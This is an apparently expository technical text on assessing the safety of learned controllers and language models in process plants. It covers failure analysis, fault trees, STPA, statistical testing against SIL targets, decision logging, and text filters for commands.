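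Systematic failures have no such rate, although they can look random. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. Such a program may run for months and then fail for no visible reason, because nobody recorded the timing that triggered the failure.

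### Wrong commands with nothing broken

A learned controller with frozen weights looks at first like ordinary software. Its weights do not wear out, its errors come from the way people built it, and they recur whenever the same inputs do. The share of wrong commands depends on the plant as well as on the controller:

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,q(x),$$

where *P(x)* is how often the plant presents the input *x*, and *q(x)* is the probability that the controller responds to it with a wrong command. Without randomness, *q* is either 0 or 1. If a controller goes wrong only at levels between 20% and 30%, and one heating decision in 1,000 falls in that band, the share is 0.1%. If the plant switches to smaller batches and one decision in ten falls there, the share rises to 10%, although nobody has touched the controller. All of this is equally true of the fixed rule with the badly mounted thermometer.

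Faults are harder to locate in a learned controller than in a fixed rule. In the ISO definitions that Khlaaf uses, a person makes an error, the error leaves a fault in the software, and the fault can produce a failure, meaning the system cannot perform a required function within specified limits. With a fixed rule, each step is easy to identify. An engineer might type 93 instead of 83, leaving the wrong number in the program, and the heater runs at 90 °C. If a learned controller heats at 90 °C, no single weight is wrong. Thousands of weights may produce the command together, and the cause may lie in the simulator, the reward, the range of levels in the training data or the choice of sensors.

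The phrase "specified limits" is also hard to apply to a learned component. Engineers often use learning because they can't write down the right command for every state. For a level of 22%, they may have no limit on the command itself, only on the resulting temperature.

Sampling adds chance to this. In the earlier example of the missing minus sign, training fixed the odds at 73 to 27, which makes them systematic, but a random draw decides each case. Unlike a hardware failure, a random error of this kind leaves nothing to repair, and the next attempt may well succeed.

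Engineers usually can't list the inputs on which a learned controller goes wrong. The vessel is an exception because its level and temperature each have only 1,000 possible readings, which makes a million combinations. A computer that takes a millisecond for each could run a frozen controller on all of them in about 17 minutes. Ten such sensors give 10³⁰ combinations, which would take more than 30 trillion years at a billion per second. A controller that also uses past readings has even more possible inputs, and so does a language model that accepts any sentence.

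Few of the software development methods that IEC 61508 recommends suit a neural network, whose behaviour is learned rather than programmed. Chambers (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, quotes the safety specialist Peter Ladkin as saying that nobody he knows who is working on the standard's next edition can see how a deep neural network could satisfy its software part. Ladkin was reporting his colleagues' opinion in a July 2025 mailing-list post, not a committee decision.

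### The vessel's FMEA, done twice

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part of a system can fail, along with the cause, the effect, and how anyone would notice. Many also score severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Khlaaf argues that FMEA doesn't suit AI-based systems. The method came from hardware engineering, where engineers have clear expectations of each part and measured failure rates, and it leaves out failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

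The table tests this argument on the vessel. In the second column, the two-line rule controls the heater. In the third, a learned controller on a separate computer sets `Heater` directly from the level and temperature readings. Engineers trained it only on levels between 40% and 90%. Both designs have the same SIS trip at 90 °C.

| Failure mode | With the fixed rule | With the learned controller | What happens to the row |
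|---|---|---|---|
| PLC's contactor welds shut | Wear; heater stays on until the trip acts | Same cause and effect | Survives, but may lose its rate |
| PLC's thermometer sticks at 60 °C | Wear; the rule keeps permitting heat | Same cause and rate; only a test reveals the effect | Survives in part |
| Heat above 83 °C with healthy hardware | Wrong threshold or badly placed probe | Something in the training | Loses its stated cause |
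| Unfamiliar input | A reader can work out the command at any level | At 22%, nobody knows the command without running the network | New |
| Drift | Thermometer slowly reads lower | Same, and the plant may also move away from the training data | Partly new |
| Plausible but wrong value | Follows from a mistake in the rule | Can occur in any state, within every limit | New |
| Late answer | The watchdog limits the delay | The separate computer may be slow or silent | New |
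| Oscillating commands | Possible close to 83.0 °C | Possible at any temperature | Partly new |
| Silent change after a model update | Engineers can compare the old and new lines | All weights may change under the same name | New |

Khlaaf's argument holds for some of these rows but is too sweeping for others. The contactor and the thermometer are still hardware with manufacturers' data, and an engineer who skipped the FMEA could overlook their failures. But the learned controller still affects how the system responds to those failures. An engineer can tell how the fixed rule will respond to a stuck thermometer by reading the rule. A learned controller may also use the temperature's rate of change, and then a reading that stays at exactly 60.0 °C while the heater is on may be unlike anything in its training data.

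The third row never had a rate, but with a fixed rule a reviewer could find the cause and remove it before the plant started. With a learned controller the engineer has neither a cause nor a rate, so the scores become arbitrary. If severity is 9, detection is 7 and occurrence could be anything from 2 to 8, the product lies between 126 and 504, and the row could rank near the top of the list or well down it.

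Oscillation can also invalidate the contactor's failure rate of once in 100 years, which came from plants that switched far less often. If the learned controller switches the heater on once every two seconds, the contactor closes 43,200 times a day, and one built for a million operations reaches that number in 23 days. The fixed rule can chatter too, because the heater goes off at 83.0 °C and comes back on at 82.9 °C, but an engineer can see this in the code and add a lower threshold for switching back on.

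The effect of a late answer is easy to calculate. If the separate computer takes five seconds to respond, the liquid may have warmed by 1 °C since the reading. If no answer comes and the PLC keeps the last command, liquid at 83 °C with the heater on will reach the trip temperature 35 seconds later. The designer can prevent this by having the PLC switch the heater off whenever a new command doesn't arrive in time.

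Unfamiliar inputs are a particular problem in safety because dangerous states are rare in the data. Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, compare this to airline accidents, where flight data for a given failure exist only if that failure has already happened, and may be incomplete even then. For ethylene oxide production, they found reports of past incidents but none with detailed process data over time. A controller or fault detector that learns from a plant's records therefore learns mostly from normal operation.

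A pilot at Daikin, the air-conditioning manufacturer, shows how a learned component can give a plausible but wrong answer. According to slides from the supplier, Hitachi (Yoshimura, 2025), a language model that searched past maintenance cases could handle known faults such as refrigerant leaks. For a fault similar to earlier ones, it detected a clog but not its location, and for a new fault it gave an incorrect cause, which looks the same on the screen as a correct one. A range check would not have caught the sign errors in the tests by Hofmann and colleagues, because a speed change of 10 is as valid a number as −10.

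HSE's incident analysis already included changes after commissioning, so the last row has a precedent in older systems. But an engineer can learn much less by comparing two versions of a learned component. If one line of a PLC program has changed, the comparison shows which tests to repeat, whereas two versions of a network may differ in every weight, and any earlier test result may no longer hold. If an outside supplier runs the model, it can also change without anyone at the plant doing anything.

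### Fault trees without a stable probability

FMEA starts with a part and works towards the consequences. A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and works back to its causes, which engineers connect by AND and OR until they reach basic events with known probabilities. The vessel's top event is a liquid above 95 °C. It requires heating that continues when it should stop, AND a trip that fails. With invented figures, a stuck thermometer and a welded contactor each cause such heating 0.01 times a year, and the trip fails on one occasion in 100. For the fixed rule, leaving out design mistakes, this gives

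$$(0.01 + 0.01) \times 0.01 = 0.0002 \text{ per year},$$

or once in 5,000 years. The learned controller adds a basic event, a command to heat when the liquid is already too hot, with a rate *c*:

$$(0.02 + c) \times 0.01.$$

If *c* is once in 100 years, the top event happens about once in 3,300 years. If *c* is once in two years, it happens about once in 190 years. The tree is still correct, and it still shows that overheating needs both a wrong command and a failed trip, but it no longer gives a frequency for the top event.

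Even a long record of operation may not give a usable *c*, because the rate changes with the batches the plant makes and with each model update. Wrong commands also come in clusters. A frozen controller that overheats the vessel at a level of 25% will do so in every batch at that level, so an average of once a year may mean ten wrong commands in one week and none for the rest of the decade. The multiplication also assumes that a wrong command and a failed trip are independent, but a common cause, such as two badly mounted thermometers, could produce both.

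More advanced mathematics helps only to some extent. Probabilistic model checking software computes how likely a system is to reach a given state, using a model of its possible changes and their probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes its use in assessing SILs and in fault trees for railway infrastructure. In an early case, engineers combined it with FMEA to compare two airbag designs against the relevant safety standards and identify what caused the violations. All these uses require failure rates as input. For data-driven models whose probabilities are uncertain, researchers have developed uncertain Markov models, which represent that uncertainty explicitly. A range for *c* then gives a range for the result, as in the calculation above.

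Engineers can also analyze failures without the probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that a Markov decision process, a model with both random events and free choices, lets software compute the worst case over all possible choices. Security studies use the free choices to represent an attacker, and an analyst of the vessel could use them to represent the learned controller, assuming it picks the worst possible command, full heat, on every scan. The result then depends only on the trip, so errors in estimating *c* cannot affect it.

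The drawback is that the learned controller gets no credit for good behaviour, even after ten years without a mistake. This seems acceptable for a plant with an independent trip, and it goes only a little further than HSE's existing practice for basic control systems.

### Hazard analysis that starts from the action

The FMEA can no longer list a cause for the row on overheating with healthy hardware, because FMEA starts from a failed part. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, doesn't require a failed part. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws who or what controls what, and then asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller doesn't give the command when the process needs it; gives it when it is dangerous; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or applies it for too long or too short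 a time.

For the command to switch on the vessel's heater, the answers might be as follows:

| Way of being unsafe | The heater command |
|---|---|
| Missing | Batch stays cold; a financial loss but no hazard here |
| Given when dangerous | Heat with the liquid at 83 °C or above, or the level at 20% or below |
| Wrong time or order | Heat before filling has finished |
| Wrong duration | Heat continues after the liquid reaches 83 °C |

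The table is the same whether a relay, a PLC, a neural network or a language model gives the command. The analyst can turn each dangerous entry into a constraint, and the constraint from the second row is the interlock in the original two-line rule. Software can enforce these constraints even if no one knows why the controller issued a command that would break one.

Khlaaf makes a related distinction between what a system is for and what it must never do. In one of her examples, the system requirement for a self-driving car is to get into the right lane for a turn. A safety requirement derived from it forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared. A car can meet the system requirement and still cause a crash, so she objects to treating a system as safe just because it does what its makers intended.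 She recommends system-level methods such as MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. She also recommends writing down the conditions the system was designed to operate in, known as its operational design domain. For the learned heater controller, that document would begin with levels between 40% and 90%.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), long used in chemical plants, also starts from the process rather than the part. A team asks what would happen if, say, the temperature were higher or the flow lower than intended. Amblard and colleagues describe the study as mandatory before a plant starts and due for revision every few years. A supplier may replace a model several times between revisions.

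The last step of STPA, in which the analyst asks how each unsafe action could come about, is harder with a learned controller. Possible causes include a false reading, a delay, and a controller with a wrong model of the process. For a learned controller, the last of these is a correct entry, but it doesn't identify anything an engineer can repair. The same opacity kept the cause out of the FMEA table, but in STPA the analyst has already written the constraints by this step.

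STPA also needs a list of actions. In the demonstrator by Hofmann and colleagues, two of the three tools could change a value and there were four parameters. That makes eight possible kinds of change and 32 questions, which a team can answer in a day or two. There is no such list for an agent that can write to any variable in the plant, or write and run its own programs. In that case, the most useful outcome of an STPA may be the decision to remove the tool that lets the agent do this.

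Some harm comes from a series of actions that are each allowed. Holding the vessel at 82 °C for six hours may ruin the product without breaking any rule in the table, and the analysis will include this only if someone on the team thinks of it. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't show that a safety function reaches a particular SIL. In practice, a constraint on the liquid's temperature is a constraint on a thermometer's reading.

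### A drifting sensor in a simulated kiln

The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reports on a trial at RISE, Sweden's state-owned research institute, in which AI agents supervised a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill. The agents monitored the drying, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the tested models identified the fault, no alarm sounded, and the timber was damaged in the simulation.

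The preset limits did not prevent the damage. Such limits can keep an agent from requesting an extreme temperature, but a moderate temperature can also be wrong for the timber in the kiln. The missing alarm probably has a similar explanation. According to Amblard and colleagues, the most common aid for plant operators is an alarm that goes off when a value reaches a preset threshold, and a false reading within the normal range would not set it off.

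It is hard to say how much the result proves about the agents, because Elektroniktidningen does not name the models, list the other sensors, or give the number of runs or the size of the drift. It also mentions no comparison with a conventional fault detector or an experienced operator on the same data. A fixed rule that relied on the same sensor would have made the same mistake. The trial is also early work from OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT that runs from April 2026 to April 2029, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*. The trial does count against the hope that a general-purpose model, once connected to a plant, will notice by itself that a sensor has gone wrong.

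Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, emphasizes the agent's tools, because he thinks they determine how good it can be, through what they let it see, and how dangerous, through what they let it do. RISE is working on ways to supply the missing context with the readings: what a sensor measures, in which unit, where it sits, and which values are reasonable. For example, a temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system. A list of reasonable values would help software interpret such a reading, but it would not help detect a drift that stays within those values. The sensor's position is more useful for detecting that drift, because software can use it to identify which other sensors should give consistent readings.

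In the vessel, comparing two thermometers could reveal slow drift. Suppose the PLC's thermometer reads 0.5 °C lower each month. After 14 months it is 7 °C too low, and the interlock permits heating up to the trip at 90 °C. No reading has looked unusual, and the rate of warming looks normal because an error that shifts every reading equally cancels out. If the PLC can also read the SIS thermometer, a rule that raises an alarm when the two differ by more than 2 °C would detect the drift during the fifth month. The rule takes one line of code and no learning, but it fails if both thermometers drift together.

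Learned components can help to write such rules. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) describes *Argos*, a system for monitoring cloud computers in which language-model agents generate, check and refine readable detection rules. Amblard and colleagues used a program to learn readable probabilistic rules from 125 simulated runs for each failure and simulation mode, and these rules could outperform a random forest and a small neural network, two standard machine-learning methods. Engineers can review learned rules of this kind like any others, which partly restores the cause missing from the FMEA row.

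The learned rules still cover only failures that the researchers chose to simulate. The recordings that follow the process over time stop 100 seconds after each disturbance, so they contain no example of a sensor that drifts over months. To detect such drift, engineers would have to simulate it first, as RISE did.

### Replaying a decision

After an incident, investigators want to know what the learned component received, what it produced and what happened to the result. They can't reconstruct this later from the plant's ordinary records, which usually hold the measurements and commands but not the text or settings that a model worked with. A language model that supplies the vessel's `HeatRequest`, with the interlock still in force, might leave a record like this one:

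```
inputs read      14:02:07.31   level 24.1 %   temperature 81.6 °C
instructions     file 18, full text stored
model            heater-assistant, checksum 9f3c...
settings         temperature 0, seed 0, server version 112
tool results     recipe lookup: "bring to 80-85 °C"
raw output       HeatRequest = TRUE
checks           level > 20: pass    temperature < 83: pass    (rules v3)
sent to PLC      14:02:09.12
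contactor        closed 14:02:09.15
```

The checksum, a short number computed from the weights, matters more than the model's name, because the name can stay the same after an update. The record needs the model's raw output as well as the command, since the software that converts one into the other may have parsed the output incorrectly. The clocks on the PLC and the model's server also have to match, because with a two-second difference the record may show the heater switching on before the request.

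Engineers should log the result of every check, even when the check blocks a command. A blocked command does not affect the equipment, so the log is the only evidence of how often the model issues forbidden commands. The log for a small controller is a manageable size. At 100 decisions a second and 200 bytes per decision, it takes up about 1.7 gigabytes a day. A language model that makes a few decisions an hour produces less data, unless it also receives images.

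In this invented incident, the SIS trip cut the heater at 14:02:19, ten seconds after the contactor closed. At 0.2 °C per second, the liquid must have been at about 88 °C when heating began, not 81.6 °C. When the investigators replay the decision, they get the same request and every check passes again. The replay doesn't show the cause, because the log contains the thermometer's reading and not the liquid's true temperature. The cause is that the PLC's thermometer sits in the vapour when the level is 24.1%, and someone has to inspect the vessel to find this.

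The investigators can then change the input and run the model again. If it stops requesting heat at a reading of 88.0 °C, it had responded sensibly to a false measurement. If it still requests heat at 88.0 °C and stops only when they delete the recipe's words about 80–85 °C, they have found something the decision depends on, but not why training gave those words more influence than the temperature, or which other phrases would have the same effect. With a PLC, they could find the reason by reading the rung. Asking the model for its reasons produces a new text, which may be as wrong as the spoken confirmations in Hofmann and colleagues' system.

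A plant that uses a model over the internet may not get even this far, because it has no copy of the weights and the supplier may have withdrawn that version before anyone investigates. A learned component also needs more testing after a repair. An engineer who finds a wrong threshold in the interlock changes one number and rechecks two conditions. Retraining the model or rewording its instructions may correct the decision at 88.0 °C but change others that nobody has looked at, so the component needs a new round of tests before it returns to the plant.

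## How much testing shows that failures are rare enough?

The length of that new round of tests depends on how rare the failures have to be. The SILs of IEC 61508 set numerical limits, in units that depend on how often the safety function is needed. A low-demand function is needed no more than once a year (*Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, 2016). For such a function, like the vessel's trip at 90 °C, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. For functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year, the measure is dangerous failures per hour.

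| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The weakest low-demand grade starts at roughly the reliability of a human operator. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, or one in 100 at best.

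Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that IEC 61508 sets no such numbers for software. Khlaaf goes further and calls it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software as if it failed at random. But the inputs do vary by chance, so the share of wrong commands, *p* in the earlier formula, is a real quantity that tests can bound. Khlaaf's objection still matters because engineers cannot tell from a bound on *p* which design mistake to correct.

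### Counting trials without a failure

If a component fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that *n* trials in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

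For a failure rate λ per hour, the probability of *t* hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the same reasoning gives *t* ≈ 3/λ. The table shows how much failure-free testing is needed to demonstrate the upper edge of each SIL band.

| SIL | Failure-free demands (low demand) | Failure-free operation (continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| 2 | 299 | 3 million hours, or 340 years |
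| 3 | 2,995 | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
| 4 | 29,956 | 300 million hours, or 34,000 years |

At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and everything takes about half as long again.

Sufficient testing is feasible for the low-demand column. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The regulator recommended 99% confidence, which requires 4,603 demands for a limit of 0.001. The computer went through 5,000 simulated demands.

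A single plant could not complete the testing in the continuous column, even for SIL 1. The problem is worse in aviation, where *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the limit for key components at one failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that a billion-hour test would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. They also give a rule of thumb that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about even.

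A test can also allow some failures if it is large enough. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example about recognising stop signs that accepts fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images. With 148 misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 0.17%. Bishop and Povyakalo expect engineers testing nuclear protection software to correct any fault they find and restart the count from zero.

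Starting again is risky with learned components because retraining is easy and a team may try many versions. A version whose failure probability is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a team tests up to 14 such versions and stops at the first that passes, the chance that one will pass is 51%. The record should therefore include the versions that failed.

### From errors per decision to errors per year

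Developers usually report accuracy, the share of correct answers. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, notes that typical accuracy targets for AI models are 80–99%, which falls short of what SILs require. Accuracy and SIL requirements use different units, so comparing them requires multiplying the model's error rate by the number of decisions it makes. A controller that decides every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions an hour and about 3.15 million a year.

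| Errors per decision | Errors at one decision every 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (99% accuracy) | 86 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 315 a year |
| 1 in a million | 3 a year |

These are errors before any check acts. If the same controller made a decision on every 10-millisecond scan, an error rate of one in a million would mean almost nine errors a day.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) uses the hourly failure limit and the rate of requests to set the performance a learned component has to reach. For the vessel, a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and 360 decisions an hour give

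$$\frac{10^{-5}}{360} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-8},$$

or one dangerous error in 36 million decisions. A component that decides only once an hour could make one in 100,000.

Many wrong decisions are harmless. For example, heating the vessel a minute too early at 40 °C only wastes a little electricity. If only one wrong command in 1,000 came when the liquid was already too hot, three wrong commands a year would mean one dangerous command about every 300 years. But testers need separate evidence for that fraction, because a learned controller may make errors more often in dangerous states than in others.

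### Whether the trials count

The 3/*n* rule depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Bishop and Povyakalo list those that IEC 61508 gives for low-demand functions. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in operation, the runs must be independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and the testers must have an adequate way to detect every failure. There must be more than 100 tests, with no failures. The rule and its conditions apply to one fixed version of the component.

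A change in the distribution of inputs can invalidate a test result without anyone noticing. The earlier controller, which always fails at levels between 20% and 30%, has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 random trials when only one decision in 1,000 falls in that band. If the plant then switches to smaller batches, more decisions fall in the band, and the controller's failure probability rises to a hundred times the limit that the test appeared to establish. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) explains that this matters particularly for learned components because their failures are not spread evenly across inputs. If they were, and the tests covered enough inputs, the pass rate would be a suitable estimate.

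Ladkin gives the example of critical software with a maintenance mode, in which it does not perform its normal function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's operating records contain no such combination, but if it occurs now and then at the customer's plant, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise identical. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

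Trials must be independent, which often reduces their number drastically. Suppose each batch takes eight hours. In a year the controller makes 3.15 million decisions but runs only 1,095 batches, and consecutive decisions within a batch concern almost the same level and temperature. If the controller makes the right decision when the level is 60%, it will probably make the next one correctly too. If each batch therefore counts as one trial, a year without an error supports an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate per batch. Dividing 3 by 3.15 million to claim a limit of one error in a million decisions counts the same evidence thousands of times.

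Components with memory need a similar correction. Ladkin discusses a customer who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function because it has run for 100 million hours without a failure. The system's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it was switched on, so the natural trial is a whole run from startup to shutdown, and hardly any two runs have the same inputs. He concludes that it is close to infeasible to establish the system's reliability this way. An agent that carries its conversation from one task to the next has the same problem, which engineers can reduce by clearing the conversation after each task. Memory is not a problem if it covers a short, defined period. For example, a function that reacts to a fast temperature rise has to remember recent readings, but the tester can treat each sequence of readings as one input.

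Testers also have to be able to recognize a failure. This is easy for a reactor protection system, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. It is much harder for a model that suggests a drying temperature or the cause of a fault, because the testers may not know the right answer. Any error they miss counts as a success, which makes the estimated limit on the failure rate too low.

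Finally, the count applies to only one version of the model. If a supplier updates a model every month, each version runs for about 730 hours in a given plant before the next replaces it. Even with no failures, those hours show only that the failure rate is below about one in ten days. If a controller keeps learning in operation, there is never a count for the version that will make the next decision.

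### Running the same input many times

Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so testers often repeat it. Suppose a model receives the command "reduce the speed by 10" 299 times, with sampling switched on, and gets it right every time. These results show with 95% confidence that the model fails on this command, in this context, less than 1% of the time. They do not show how it handles other wordings, such as "take 10 off the speed". If the model's output is fully reproducible, the 299 runs count as only one trial.

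In the formula $p = \sum_x P(x)\,q(x)$, running one input repeatedly estimates *q* for that input, but the plant's failure rate *p* is the sum over all inputs. A team that has time for 3,000 runs could try 3,000 different commands once each, drawn at random from what operators really say. If all succeed, *p* is below 0.1%, whether the model's errors are consistent or occasional. If the team instead ran 30 commands 100 times each and every run succeeded, the model could still fail every time on 9.5% of all commands.

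Hofmann and colleagues tried 50 commands once each on every model. This covers more commands than repeating a few would, but 50 is still a small number. Even a perfect score would have left an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate, and only if the 50 commands were a fair sample of what operators ask for. Repeating a command is more useful after a failure, when an engineer wants to know whether the model always gets it wrong.

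### Simulation and tests of rare situations

Simulation removes the shortage of testing time. A thousand copies of a vessel simulator, each running 100 times faster than the real vessel, would complete 300,000 hours in three hours. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that testers of protection software can speed up testing by leaving out the waiting between demands if the system returns to the same initial state after each demand and its response does not depend on how long it has been waiting.

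The resulting limit applies only to the simulator. If its programmer assumed that the thermometer always sits in the liquid, no amount of simulated testing will show what happens when the liquid drops below it. If the controller also learned in that simulator, the mistake affects both its training and its testing.

The stop-sign example offers a useful way to account for this. It separates failures within the conditions that the test represents from the probability that the component operates outside them. Applied to simulation, this gives

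$$p_\text{plant} \le p_\text{simulated} + m,$$

where *m* is the probability that the plant gets into a situation that the simulator does not represent correctly. Three million simulated trials without a failure bring the first term down to one in a million. But engineers can only estimate *m* by comparing the simulator with the plant, and 299 comparisons without a mismatch leave it at up to 1%. The total is then also about 1%, and running more simulations will not improve it.

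A simulation is more convincing when it reveals a failure than when it doesn't. One simulated kiln with a drifting sensor was enough to show that the agents at RISE could miss such a fault, and that result doesn't depend on how often sensors drift. An engineer still has to check that the failure isn't an artefact of the simulator, but that takes one investigation rather than thousands of trials.

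Accelerated scenario testing concentrates on rare, difficult situations and then weights the results by how often those situations occur. In the vessel, levels between 20% and 30% make up 0.1% of decisions. If 2,995 independent trials in that band all succeed, the failure rate there is taken to be below 0.1%, so the band adds less than one in a million to the overall failure rate. Random testing would need about three million trials to find as many cases in the band. If the plant changes its batches and the band comes to make up 10% of decisions, the engineer can keep the test result and change only the weight, which puts the band's contribution below one in 10,000.

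This works for situations that someone has thought of. The weights also have to be right, and the other 99.9% of decisions still need separate tests. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) therefore begins with a complete list of the conditions in which an aircraft's model will operate and their expected proportions. For an airport camera, the list might include weather, time of day and type of runway. Nobody can write a complete list of what operators may say to a language model.

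### Confidence that comes before the tests

Regulators certify aircraft without testing them for 115,000 years because they also examine how engineers designed and built them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to combine the two kinds of evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference. Let *c* be the confidence, before any test, that a system has no faults. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After *n* hours without a failure, the probability of another *m* hours without one is

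$$\frac{c + (1-c)\,e^{-\lambda(n+m)}}{c + (1-c)\,e^{-\lambda n}}.$$

With *c* at 95% and *m* ten times *n*, this is at least 96% for every possible λ. Without prior confidence, the rule of thumb gave even odds of no failure over a period only as long as the test. A second idea, bootstrapping, is to gather the evidence in stages. The first year with a few installed systems might involve 100,000 hours of operation, for which 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. If that year passes without a failure, it becomes the evidence for a longer period with more systems.

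Bloomfield and Rushby report that Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, criticises bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience. He accepts it when there is sound prior confidence, but notes that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the risk is tolerable from the start and that later experience only lowers the estimated risk.

For most learned components, a high *c* is hard to justify. Nearly all of the 96% comes from *c*, since the formula gives at least 95% before the first test. This confidence is supposed to come from a thorough understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. A model that answers 99% of test questions correctly is certain to have faults, so *c* is zero and the formula reduces to $e^{-\lambda m}$, which no longer depends on the failure-free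 hours. Confidence could still be high for a narrower claim, such as that the model never commands heat above 83 °C. For the vessel's frozen two-input controller, the exhaustive run described earlier would settle that claim for every possible reading, which no statistical test can do.

### Working back from the safety target

The methods so far start with a component and ask how good it is. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts with the harm that the system must prevent. His example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows it to miss a sign in no more than two of 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images during each approach, and ordinary code confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six. The system therefore fails when the network misses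 the sign in seven or more images. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, the requirement is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i} \le 0.0002.$$

This holds for *p* up to about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could be part of a system that misses only one sign in 20,000. The derivation shows why accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a model is good enough. An accuracy of 90% is ample here but would be far too low for a controller whose every output reaches the heater.

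The calculation treats the 12 images as independent, though Pai acknowledges that they are not. Fog or a dirty lens affects all of them. In the extreme case, the network either finds the sign in every image or misses it in every image, and the system fails in one approach out of ten, 500 times more often than the target allows. Pai argues that engineers must verify the system with realistic, correlated images, which is right. He also argues that the requirements meet the target by construction, because he uses the formula only to set them, but this holds only if the misses are independent. If they are not, a network can satisfy the limit of 0.1 per image while the whole system fails more often than the target allows.

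The derived figure doesn't save much testing either. Pai calculates that it takes 26,393 independent images to bound the difference between measured and true performance closely enough, and consecutive frames from one approach don't count as independent. He notes that this figure is pessimistic and that other methods could lower it. Testing the target directly would take about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, the European aviation regulator EASA regards an estimate of the failure probability as necessary but not sufficient.

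The same approach works for the vessel. Suppose its owner accepts overheating once in 1,000 years. With the earlier fault tree's figures for hardware faults and trip failures, the learned controller may issue a dangerous command at a rate *c* of

$$(0.02 + c) \times 0.01 = 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 0.08 \text{ per year},$$

or once in 12.5 years. The trip already makes this target far easier than it would otherwise be, yet demonstrating it still takes about 37 years without a dangerous command. Forty identical vessels with the same frozen controller could supply that evidence in one year, provided that they make the same mix of batches and that nobody updates the controller in the meantime.

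## What can a filter that reads only the command text decide?

Engineers who cannot wait 37 years for evidence about a learned controller can at least inspect its inputs and outputs. One existing tool for this is the text filter that chat services use to screen messages for harmful content. The filter receives only the wording of a request or reply, with no thermometer reading or information on whether a guard is closed.

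A filter could be added to the system by Hofmann and colleagues, in which a language model changes values on a spray-coating machine. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) point out in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* that this design has no safety check between the model and the controller. They also tested what language models and filters can decide about such commands.

### Word rules and trained classifiers

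A word rule searches the text for listed words or patterns. A rule that holds every command containing "bypass" takes one line of code and always gives the same result for the same text. It would hold "bypass the light curtain", but also "open the bypass valve", an ordinary command in a plant where a pipe leads around a pump. It would pass harmful requests worded in ways its author did not foresee.

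A trained classifier learns the distinction from labelled examples instead. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM built one. In the first phase, three people independently labelled each of 7,000 pairs of request and reply as safe or unsafe. Their guidelines listed categories such as violence, bias and profanity, and also covered anything unsafe by common sense. The researchers also generated harmless examples that contain alarming words, modelled on questions such as how to smash a ball in tennis.

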